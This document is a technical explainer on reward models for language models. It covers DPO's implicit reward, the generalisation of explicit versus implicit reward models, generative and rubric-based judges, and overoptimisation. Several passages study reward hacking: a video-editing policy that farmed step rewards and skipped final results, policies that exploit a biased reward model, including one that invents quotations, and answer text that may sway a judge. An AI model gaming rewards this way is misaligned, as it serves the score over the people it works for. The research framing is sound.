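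Adding step scores to a score for the final result can cause similar trouble. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) used a fixed weight on step scores when training a model to edit videos. After 30 updates, the step reward was still rising, but the reward for the final result had begun to fall. The model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Lowering the weight on step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. On the first three types of task, the model then averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 when trained on final results alone.

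## Rewards read off a language model's own probabilities

A process reward model scores each step with a trained head. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead scores an answer by comparing the probability that the trained policy gives it with the probability that the starting model gave it, so it needs no score head.

### From a reward to a policy and back

If the policy can be any distribution over answers, the best one under RLHF's objective, with a KL penalty of weight β, is

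π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition of π*, the objective for any policy π equals

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*. Taking logarithms of the first formula and rearranging gives

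r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy so that the predicted choices match the labellers' choices as closely as possible. This single fit replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

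In the mitochondria example, the scores were 1.23 for the correct answer and −0.92 for the wrong one. Suppose these are the only two answers, the starting model writes each half the time, and β is 1. The best policy then writes the correct answer 89.6% of the time. The implicit rewards are log(0.896/0.5) = 0.58 for the correct answer and log(0.104/0.5) = −1.57 for the wrong one. Both are 0.65 below the original scores, so the gap between them is still 2.15.

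### Limited policies and limited rewards

If the policy can be any distribution, DPO can express every preference that an explicit reward function can. Every reward function has a best policy, and that policy's implicit reward differs from the original only by a constant for each prompt. With unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and RLHF then produce the same policy.

A real language model has a limited number of parameters, so it can't produce every distribution. Each distribution it can't produce corresponds to a reward that DPO can't express. RLHF is limited to the same class of policies, but its separate reward model can express rewards that the policy class can't.

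*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows the consequences with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. If β is 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, apart from a shared constant. No value of θ ranks the answers correctly, because B comes first only if θ is negative, and a negative θ puts A below C.

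DPO converges to the closest reward in the class. As in the word-count example, which reward is closest depends on how often labellers compared each pair. The table shows the result with unlimited Bradley-Terry data and β = 1.

| Training | θ | Share of answers that are B | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, only A against C | 1 | 9% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
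| DPO, only A against B | −0.5 | 51% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 66% | 1.42 |

When labellers compare only A and C, θ = 1 reproduces their choices exactly. But changing θ to make A more likely also makes B, the best answer, less likely than it was before training, and the policy's average reward falls below the starting model's. RLHF searches the same values of θ but maximises the true reward directly, so once the reward model is correct, it no longer matters how often each pair is compared.

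The paper proposes a correction, AuxDPO, that adds a free adjustment to each answer's score during training. Unrestricted adjustments could fit every choice without changing the policy, so AuxDPO allows only adjustments that would leave RLHF's best policy unchanged. In the example, A and B must get the same adjustment. With θ = −0.5 and an adjustment of 1.5 for both, the scores are exactly 1, 2 and 0. These scores fit every comparison, so θ ends at −0.5 however often labellers compared each pair, provided the comparisons link all three answers.

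The restriction relies on an approximation that works best when β is large and the policy stays close to the starting model. With β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and RLHF gives θ = −0.053. With β = 1, the θ from AuxDPO is only half the θ from RLHF.

For language models, AuxDPO uses one adjustment for each answer in the dataset and a penalty that approximately enforces the restriction. Before training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects such as law and chemistry. It answered 27.1% correctly after training with ordinary DPO and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. The comparison covered only DPO and two related methods, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO matches RLHF. Some of the gain may come from the adjustments compensating for noisy labels, which would help even if the policy class were large enough.

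### Which limit does more harm

RLHF has two function classes, one for the reward model and one for the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows how limits on each class affect the final policy. The analysis assumes unlimited Bradley-Terry data and exact optimisation, and scores policies by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
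|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Same result | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy class doesn't | RLHF does at least as well | Either can do better |

If the reward model class and the policy class are both too small but can express the same rewards, using a reward model and using DPO work equally well. Both methods fit the same set of rewards to the same data, and the policy can match the fitted reward exactly.

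Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be the limiting factor, because it has a harder function to learn. Suppose correct answers earn 2 and wrong answers earn 0. After opening with "First", the starting model reaches a correct answer 80% of the time, but after "Obviously" it does so only 20% of the time. A reward model only has to recognise a correct answer. With β = 1, the best policy must also multiply the odds of "First" over "Obviously" by

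(0.8e² + 0.2) / (0.2e² + 0.8) = 2.7,

although the reward doesn't depend on the opening word. The policy's parameters therefore have to capture both what makes an answer correct and how the starting model tends to continue from every opening. This may be why developers can get acceptable results with a reward model much smaller than the policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

The researchers tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its head and last layer. They compared RLHF with an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes. RLHF did better when only the policy was restricted. DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted and when both were. The researchers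 attribute the latter result to their reward model being especially weak. Because they imposed the limits themselves, the experiment doesn't show how severe such limits are in deployed language models.

More comparisons of the same kind can't remove these limits. Shi and colleagues prove that even the online version can't always close the gap with RLHF when the policy class is too small, though their proof covers only one sophisticated way of choosing which answers to compare.

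Limited data can also put DPO at a disadvantage, even when both classes are large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a case with two-token answers in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks like k log d / n, while DPO's can shrink no faster than d / n. The gap arises because the starting model's probabilities make the policy's target depend on many features even if the reward depends on few. They cite a measurement of k at 4.2% to 7.5% of d. For 4,096 features, and ignoring the unknown constants, DPO's error would then be about 1.6 to 2.9 times the reward model's. Unlike the misspecification above, this disadvantage shrinks with more data.

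### The same network with a different way of scoring

Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models are usually worse than explicit ones at ranking answers they haven't seen. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of the score head. They train an explicit reward model, which has a linear head, and an implicit one from the same language model, using the same comparisons and the same loss.

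The reason is easiest to see with one-word answers and a frozen body. Suppose people prefer "yes" to "no". In an explicit reward model, this comparison moves the head's weights in the direction of h("yes") − h("no"), where h is the answer's vector. The score of any other answer then changes in proportion to

h(other answer) · (h("yes") − h("no")).

If pretraining has placed "sure" near "yes" and "never" near "no", the explicit model learns to score "sure" above "never" without seeing either word during reward training.

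An implicit reward model uses the language model's last layer, which has a separate row of weights for each word in the vocabulary. Training on the comparison between "yes" and "no" changes only those two words' rows. The ratio between the probabilities of "sure" and "never" therefore doesn't change, and their implicit rewards remain tied. Razin and colleagues prove that, as a result, the implicit model gets exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen words, however well the model's body represents their meanings.

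This is a soft limit, because comparisons that include "sure" and "never" would move their rows.

An implicit model can do worse than chance on longer answers. Suppose training raises the probability of "yes" after "the answer is" from 50% to 75%, which leaves the other words 25% to share instead of 50%. If they all shrink in proportion, "certainly" becomes half as likely, and its implicit reward falls by 0.69β even though it means the same as "yes". If training also lowers "no" after "my judgement:" from 50% to 25%, "nope" becomes 1.5 times as likely and its implicit reward rises by 0.41β. The model has learned to score "yes" above "no", but it also scores "nope" above "certainly".

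### Tests with reworded answers

Razin and colleagues found this reversal in a small experiment with four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each preferred answer was one of four fixed phrases expressing agreement, and each rejected answer was one of four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these phrases perfectly. When the answers were rephrased and the prompts were new, the explicit models still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only 1.9% correctly. The researchers trained the whole network, so the effect doesn't depend on freezing the body.

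They then trained on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They repeated the training three times for each model. GPT-4.1 reworded the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy, including on tests of mathematics and code, which differ more from the training data.

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
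|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Both kinds of model ranked more than 99% of the training comparisons correctly, so the implicit models' lower accuracy on UltraFeedback doesn't come from an inability to fit the training data. The pattern also held for other learning rates and values of β.

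The results for reworded answers are less clear than the reversal in the small experiment. The explicit models led by 10.6 percentage points on the original test answers and 10.8 on the reworded ones, so rewording hardly changed the gap. Translation narrowed it because the explicit models lost more accuracy. The researchers argue that even the original test involves rewording, since its answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. That would explain the gap on the original test, but the test doesn't separate wording from other differences between training and test answers.

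The second round of training, on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, gives stronger evidence. Both kinds of model reached 97% on held-out RewardMATH examples. On RewardBench's mathematics test, which the researchers treat as similar problems in a different form, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

After training on UltraFeedback, however, the implicit models did better on the same mathematics test, by 73.7% to 51.3%. They also did better on code after both rounds of training. Razin and colleagues don't have an explanation for these results. The choice of score head therefore affects how a reward model generalises, but neither choice is better for every kind of new data.

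### Other explanations for the gap

An implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed. Doubling the probability adds 0.69β to the reward whether it started at one in ten or one in a billion. A model can therefore score correct answers above wrong ones while almost never producing a correct answer. This counts against one earlier explanation, that implicit reward models have a harder task because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

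Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 networks with ten points each. The implicit reward model produced no correct routes when asked to write one, but on new networks it told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model.

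Two other differences, in how the models compute their scores, don't seem to explain the gap. An implicit reward depends on the vectors at every token, while an explicit one normally uses only the last token's. But explicit models that averaged the vectors from the whole answer showed the same advantage. An implicit reward also subtracts the starting model's log probability, and leaving that out didn't remove the gap. The researchers ran both checks only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback.

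The researchers also trained models to read an answer and predict "Yes" or "No" to whether it was good, and took the probability of "Yes" as the score. These models averaged 66.6% on the reworded and translated UltraFeedback answers, about the same as the explicit models, while the implicit ones averaged 60.2%. Using word probabilities therefore doesn't by itself explain the implicit models' lower average. The "Yes" or "No" models use the same two output words for every answer, so their training isn't tied to the words in the answer.

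Shi and colleagues found that reward models with a linear head learned more than DPO from small datasets, which suggests another cause. Razin and colleagues object that the mathematical result behind this relies on unusual reward models and an estimation method designed for one particular true reward. Both causes could contribute, and Razin and colleagues expect other factors to matter too.

### Whether later work has narrowed the gap

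The gap still appears in the benchmark *RMGAP*. Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers to each task in different styles, then wrote a prompt for each answer that made it the best of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family chose the right answer in 62.7% of pairs, and a DPO model built on the same base did so in 55.4%. When they had to pick the best of all four, they were right 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These models weren't a matched pair like those of Razin and colleagues, so differences in their training may account for part of the gap.

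Implicit rewards remain attractive because developers don't need a separate reward model and can split the score among tokens or steps. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses them to score an agent's individual actions, and shows that this amounts to a Bradley-Terry model that scores a whole run by summing its step rewards. An agent's record also contains text it didn't write, such as search results. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) extends the theory to cover such unpredictable responses from the environment.

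Splitting the score between steps is also a problem because training usually fixes only the total. A four-step solution with a total of 2 could have step scores of 0.5 each, or 3, −2, 0.5 and 0.5. Both fit the training data equally well, but the second penalises a step that may be sound.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same ratio of probabilities but trains it on every partial solution. The method averages the log ratios of the tokens so far, and trains this average to be high if the full solution turned out correct and low if it didn't. A sound opening sometimes leads to a wrong answer, but over many solutions the average comes to reflect how often such openings succeed. With Qwen3-0.6B, the method scored 39.1 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of locating errors in reasoning, compared with 27.8 for a DPO reward model and 25.4 for an earlier implicit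 method. The gain was smaller in choosing the best of several complete solutions, where its accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 25.1% and 26.3%.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the ratio of probabilities isn't inherently unsuitable as a reward. Their results support this, since they kept the ratio's form and changed what it was trained to predict. But they measured the gains against other implicit rewards, on reasoning problems with checkable answers. Their results don't show that an implicit reward can now match an explicit one on reworded answers in ordinary conversation, where Razin and colleagues found the gap.

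## Reward models that write out their judgement

The language reward models described so far read an answer once and return a score. They pass every answer through the same number of layers, however long it is. Some properties of a long answer take more consecutive steps to work out than those layers allow. A generative reward model can take more steps because it writes an assessment before it gives a verdict.

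### The work a fixed number of layers can do

Suppose a user asks for the final value of one variable in a program. The program starts with the numbers 1 to 5 in the variables a to e, and each line rearranges all five at once:

a, b, c, d, e = b, c, a, d, e

a, b, c, d, e = e, b, c, a, d

The variables hold 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 after the first line and 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 after the second. *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses programs like this to test how well language models track state. If an answer gives only the final value, a reward model has to compute that value itself, and the natural method takes one step per line of the program.

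Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any problem a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve can also be solved by circuits of fixed depth. They assume that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Each gate in these circuits checks whether at least, or at most, k of its inputs are on. The circuits may get larger as the input gets longer, but the number of consecutive stages stays the same. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

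Tracking five objects as they are rearranged is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰, because every other problem in NC¹ can be converted into it (*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, 2025). Theorists generally expect that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can follow five variables through programs of every length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that working out a chess position from a list of moves is equally hard.

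These limits concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the input length. It estimates that 32 layers are enough for inputs of about 100 symbols, and 80 layers for hundreds of thousands, on any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one pass. Tracking the five variables is one such problem, as it takes 120 states, one for each arrangement. The exact figures depend on how many more layers the construction needs each time the input length doubles.

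The estimates also describe what a model could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) notes that existing theories of what transformers can express don't predict which of these tasks transformers learn to perform on longer inputs. A reward model may therefore fail on a fifty-line program because of a soft limit, well before it reaches the hard one.

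An answer that shows its working is easier to score. If it lists the five values after every line, the reward model only has to check that each list follows from the one before. The model can make all these checks at once because none depends on the result of another.

### What written steps add

A transformer can also write down the intermediate values itself and read them back. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps depends on how many tokens the transformer writes before answering.

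| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results in the last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer. For example, each attention head divides its attention equally among the tokens that match best, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input instead of the whole vector.

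In the program example, the transformer writes the five values after each line. It then needs only the latest list to process the next line, however many lines came before.

The reward model has to write more as the problem grows. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which log n tokens would help, and for a program of a thousand lines, log n is only about 10. A two-sentence critique of such a program may be useful to a developer, but it is too short for the reward model to trace the variables. Replacing the score head with a language model that outputs only the letter A or B doesn't help either, because that model also runs a fixed number of layers before its verdict.

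### From criteria to a score

A generative reward model follows instructions in a prompt. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that lists criteria such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. It asks for a short comparison of two answers, followed by a verdict in a fixed format: A, B or a tie. Some models write their own criteria before judging. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, and points out that users can't replace the criteria with their own.

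For the two answers about mitochondria, the model might write in its assessment that A correctly describes respiration while B describes how proteins are made. It then writes its verdict, "A". A program can use either the letter itself or the probability the model assigned to that letter.

However, reinforcement learning usually needs a score for each answer rather than a winner for each pair. A common solution, described in *RRC*, compares each answer with a reference answer, which the current policy writes by choosing its most probable token at each step. The score is the probability that the answer beats the reference.

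Writing an assessment first makes this probability less informative. If z stands for the assessment, the overall probability of the verdict A is

P(A) = Σ P(z) · P(A | z),

where the sum covers every assessment the model might write. Once an assessment has concluded that B is wrong, P(A | z) is close to 1, whether A is slightly better or far better. *RRC* reports that the probabilities often collapse in this way. A single assessment then gives little more than a yes or no.

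Averaging several assessments recovers some of the lost information. If seven out of eight favour A, the estimate is 0.875, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.95. But eight verdicts can produce only nine different averages, and a unanimous vote gives an infinite gap. Lambert mentions that developers often set the sampling temperature to 0 to make the ratings less variable. The model then writes essentially the same assessment every time, so averaging recovers almost nothing.

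*RRC* compares each answer with several others and uses the number of wins as its score, without using probabilities. The other answers can come from the current policy or be fixed "anchor" answers from a reference policy. Counting wins is a form of Borda count, so an answer's score depends on which answers it is compared with. This method also gives every answer a score when the verdicts form a cycle.

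### Training a model to judge

Developers can use an ordinary language model as a judge without further training, or train one for the purpose. A generative verifier, for example, learns to judge whether a solution, typically to a mathematics problem, is correct. In the simplest version, training minimises −log P(correct verdict), the same loss used for next-word prediction. If people have written out the reasons for their verdicts, the model can learn to write reasons too.

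Reinforcement learning doesn't require written reasons in the training data. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) sampled eight assessments of each pair and gave each assessment a reward of 1 if its verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward, then divides the result by their standard deviation. If six verdicts are right, those six assessments each get 0.58 and the other two each get −1.73. Training then makes assessments with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

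Before either kind of training, a model with 4 billion parameters agreed with the reference verdicts on 60.0% of pairs of stories. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, while training it with GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

Raychev and colleagues had added a bonus for pairs on which most verdicts were right in both orders of presentation. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct assessment in a group, but the normalisation unintentionally cancelled the doubling when it divided by the standard deviation. The bonus therefore gave the judge almost no extra incentive to be consistent.

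### Rubrics and vetoes

A rubric splits a judgement into separate criteria. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract principles with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an answer is clear, from written feedback on about 40,800 pairs of answers. They kept only principles on which the annotators' feedback overlapped, which left 1,414 distinct ones. Their reward model takes a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. In a small check with three volunteers, the majority agreed with the extracted principle and its yes-or-no answer in 88.9% of cases.

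Developers then need a rule for combining the criteria. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for accuracy, 2 for completeness, 2 for clarity and 4 for safety, and the developer wants any unsafe answer to lose to any safe one.

| | Points other than safety | Safe | Weighted sum | With a written veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, complete and clear | 7 | No | 7 | 0 |
| Clear only | 2 | Yes | 6 | 6 |

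The weighted sum puts the unsafe answer first, even though safety has the largest weight. A safe answer may meet none of the other criteria, and an unsafe one may meet them all. To guarantee the right order, the weight on safety must therefore exceed all the others together:

w(safety) > 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

A safety weight of 8 is enough to outweigh the other criteria until someone adds another one worth 2 points. If safety is a matter of degree, no finite weight makes every small difference in safety outweigh everything else. A written rule such as "an unsafe answer gets zero" works whatever the other weights are and however many criteria are added.

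The restriction comes from adding up the criteria, so a scalar reward model can avoid it too. A developer can multiply the total by 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones, and a large enough network could learn to apply such a veto from the text.

Averaging can also undo a veto. Suppose the first answer is unsafe, but the judge detects this in only 60% of its assessments. The answer gets 0 in those assessments and the full 11 points in the rest, so it averages 4.4, more than the 4 points a safe answer gets if it meets no other criterion. Developers can prevent this by applying the veto after collecting the assessments, for example by giving zero to any answer marked unsafe in more than 10% of them.

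A rubric can also be wrong, or the judge can misapply a good one. *RubricBench* (2026) provides rubrics that people wrote from the instructions alone, as a standard for model-written rubrics. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies the failures of rubric-based judging on RewardBench 2, with a separate category for errors the rubric didn't cause.

### Comparisons on benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) reported that the best reward models with a score head did better than the best generative ones on its benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed results on a harder successor. The table compares the highest-scoring model, which has a score head and 8 billion parameters, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model used as a judge.

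| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The judge's lead in mathematics fits the idea that written steps help with serial problems. But the two models, both from 2025, also differ in size, training data and computation, so the table can't isolate the effect of writing.

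Size seems to matter more for generative reward models than for scalar ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little as they grew to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

*RRC* comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its scalar and generative models started from the same language models and learned from the same 40,500 preference labels, but the generative model also learned from people's written reasons. With a 3-billion-parameter base, the generative model was clearly better at ranking answers on two benchmarks.

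### Comparisons in policy training

That ranking advantage mostly disappeared when *RRC* used the verdict's probability as a reward. The table shows results for a policy that is based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasons before answering, and was trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models. The first two tests cover open-ended chat and the third covers mathematics.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
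|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

Changing how the score was extracted thus made more difference than switching from a scalar to a generative model. The main comparison doesn't include a scalar model whose scores were also converted into wins against anchors, so some of the gain may come from the conversion. The generative model also uses far more computation, since with eight anchors and eight votes it writes 64 assessments for every answer, while a scalar model reads the answer once.

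A generative reward model did only slightly better than a scalar one in a system that judges the relevance of search results for an online shop. *SHE* (2025) reports a macro F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy averaged across classes) of 77.66 with the generative model, 77.31 with the scalar model and 77.04 with neither.

Raychev and colleagues compared generative reward models (judges) that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with ones that output only a verdict. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit users' votes on stories, then used its verdicts to train smaller judges and to evaluate policies. At all five model sizes, the judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges trained policies to write stories, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The policies'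 best ratings differed by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

These results are weak evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse for training. The judges that reasoned were trained by reinforcement learning, while the others were trained to imitate verdicts. The reference judge was also a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When a different, larger judge compared stories from two of the settings, those from policies trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons. In one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line.

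The experiment does show that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers doesn't reliably predict how useful it will be in training. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

### Which limits written judgements remove

Written steps can remove the fixed-depth limit only if the verdict depends on them. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that, because an assessment that reaches the right verdict through a mistaken argument gets the same reward as a sound one. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a judge may learn reasoning that fits the training labels but becomes unreliable on a policy's new answers, though they didn't test this. The subtitle of *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes supervising the evaluation process as well as the verdict.

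A judge that compares pairs can also express cycles, but most training methods remove them. *RRC* counts each answer's wins. Raychev and colleagues used pairwise verdicts directly in DPO, whose implicit reward still assigns one score to each answer. In both cases, the policy learns which answers did well but not why. An assessment might explain that a single sentence is false, yet the training signal applies to the whole answer.

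The order of the answers can change a judge's verdict, as it can with other models that compare pairs. If coming first adds a constant amount to an answer's log odds, averaging the answer's log odds over both orders removes the effect. Raychev and colleagues discarded pairs on which the two orders gave opposite verdicts. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues count a pairwise judge as correct only if it picks the right answer in both orders. Scoring answers one at a time avoids the problem.

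Style can mislead both generative and scalar reward models. RM-Bench tests for this by planting errors in some answers and polishing the style of others, so that a reward model does well only if its judgements depend more on content than on style. Written instructions to ignore length and style may help, but the judge may not follow them. The judge also reads the answer as part of the same text as its instructions, and nothing in the architecture prevents a phrase in the answer such as "this response meets every criterion" from influencing the verdict.

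A generative model is still limited to the information in its text, but this limit is easier to work around than in a scalar model with fixed inputs and a single learned standard. Wang and colleagues' model accepts a new principle each time someone uses it, so the same answer can get one score for technical precision and another for being easy to follow. A doctor and a frightened patient could then have different rewards without separate reward models, as long as someone supplies the right principle for each.

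## What happens when a biased reward model is maximised

A policy can learn to write bad answers even when the reward model predicts people's choices well. Training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, and some of those answers score highest because the reward model overrates them.

### A good fit with a bad maximum

Let x be the length of an answer, from 0 to 1, and let its true quality be x − x². Quality rises to 0.25 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose a developer has ratings for answers with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and fits a straight line to them. The best line is

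0.6x + 0.027.

This line explains 97% of the variance in quality among the training answers, with a typical (root mean square) error of 0.012. It also ranks every pair of training answers correctly, because quality rises throughout the training range.

A policy that maximises the line over the full range of lengths writes answers of length 1. The line predicts a quality of 0.63 for these answers, but their actual quality is 0. Copying a randomly chosen training answer would give an average quality of 0.147.

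The error arises because the reward model is a straight line and because it was fitted to lengths from only part of the range. A parabola fitted to the same ratings, if they contained no noise, would recover x − x² and pick x = 0.5. A straight line fitted to lengths from the whole range would be flat, so it would favour neither long answers nor good ones.

### Training error and regret

Regret is the true quality of the best answer minus the true quality of the answer the policy chooses. Here it is 0.25. If a reward model's error is at most ε on every answer, the regret can't exceed 2ε, because the model underrates the best answer by at most ε and overrates the chosen one by at most ε.

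A low average error on the training data gives no such guarantee. If the root mean square error is ε, an answer that makes up a share p of the data can be off by as much as ε/√p. With the line's typical error of 0.012, an answer that appears once in 10,000 training examples could be off by 1.2, and one that never appears could be off by any amount.

When rewards add up over time, even a small error in the reward for a single state can lead to a much worse policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal worth a large reward M, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The fitted reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step in an intermediate state, which is useful only for reaching the goal. If a full cycle takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal yields about M/100 per step, while waiting in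 the intermediate state yields M/20. The best policy under the fitted reward therefore never reaches the goal.

### Features left out of the reward

The reward model in the first example receives the right input but can only fit a straight line to it. A reward can also leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case with a model in which the world has several attributes, people want more of each, and all compete for limited resources. The agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes.

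One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. Suppose that no amount can fall below 0, that ad revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, and that the reward counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

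| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True value rises at first because revenue and engagement start low, then falls while the reward keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could give up a little more of an omitted attribute to gain some of a rewarded one.

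That minimum may be harmless. The true value can fall below any given level only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and trading one attribute for another eventually stops being worthwhile, typically because of diminishing returns. The theorem also assumes that the agent keeps optimising until its reward is as high as it can be.

A language reward model can also omit a feature that people care about. If it can't distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones, a policy trained on its scores will probably invent more quotations, because inventing an apt quotation is easier than finding one. If it can't distinguish British from American spelling, training may leave the policy's spelling unchanged, because neither spelling makes a high score easier to get.

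### How much a KL penalty helps

A KL penalty can reduce the harm in the length example. Suppose 99% of the starting model's answers are spread evenly over the training range and the other 1% evenly between 0.4 and 1. The table shows the best policy under the fitted line for several penalty weights.

| Penalty weight | Answers longer than 0.4 | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
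| Starting model | 1% | 0.150 | 0.147 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.171 | 0.162 |
| 0.12 | 13% | 0.228 | 0.175 |
| 0.06 | 73% | 0.473 | 0.113 |
| 0.03 | over 99% | 0.596 | 0.045 |

With a weight of 0.12, the policy is better than the starting model. With smaller weights, the reward model's score keeps rising but true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. The scores alone don't show which weight is best.

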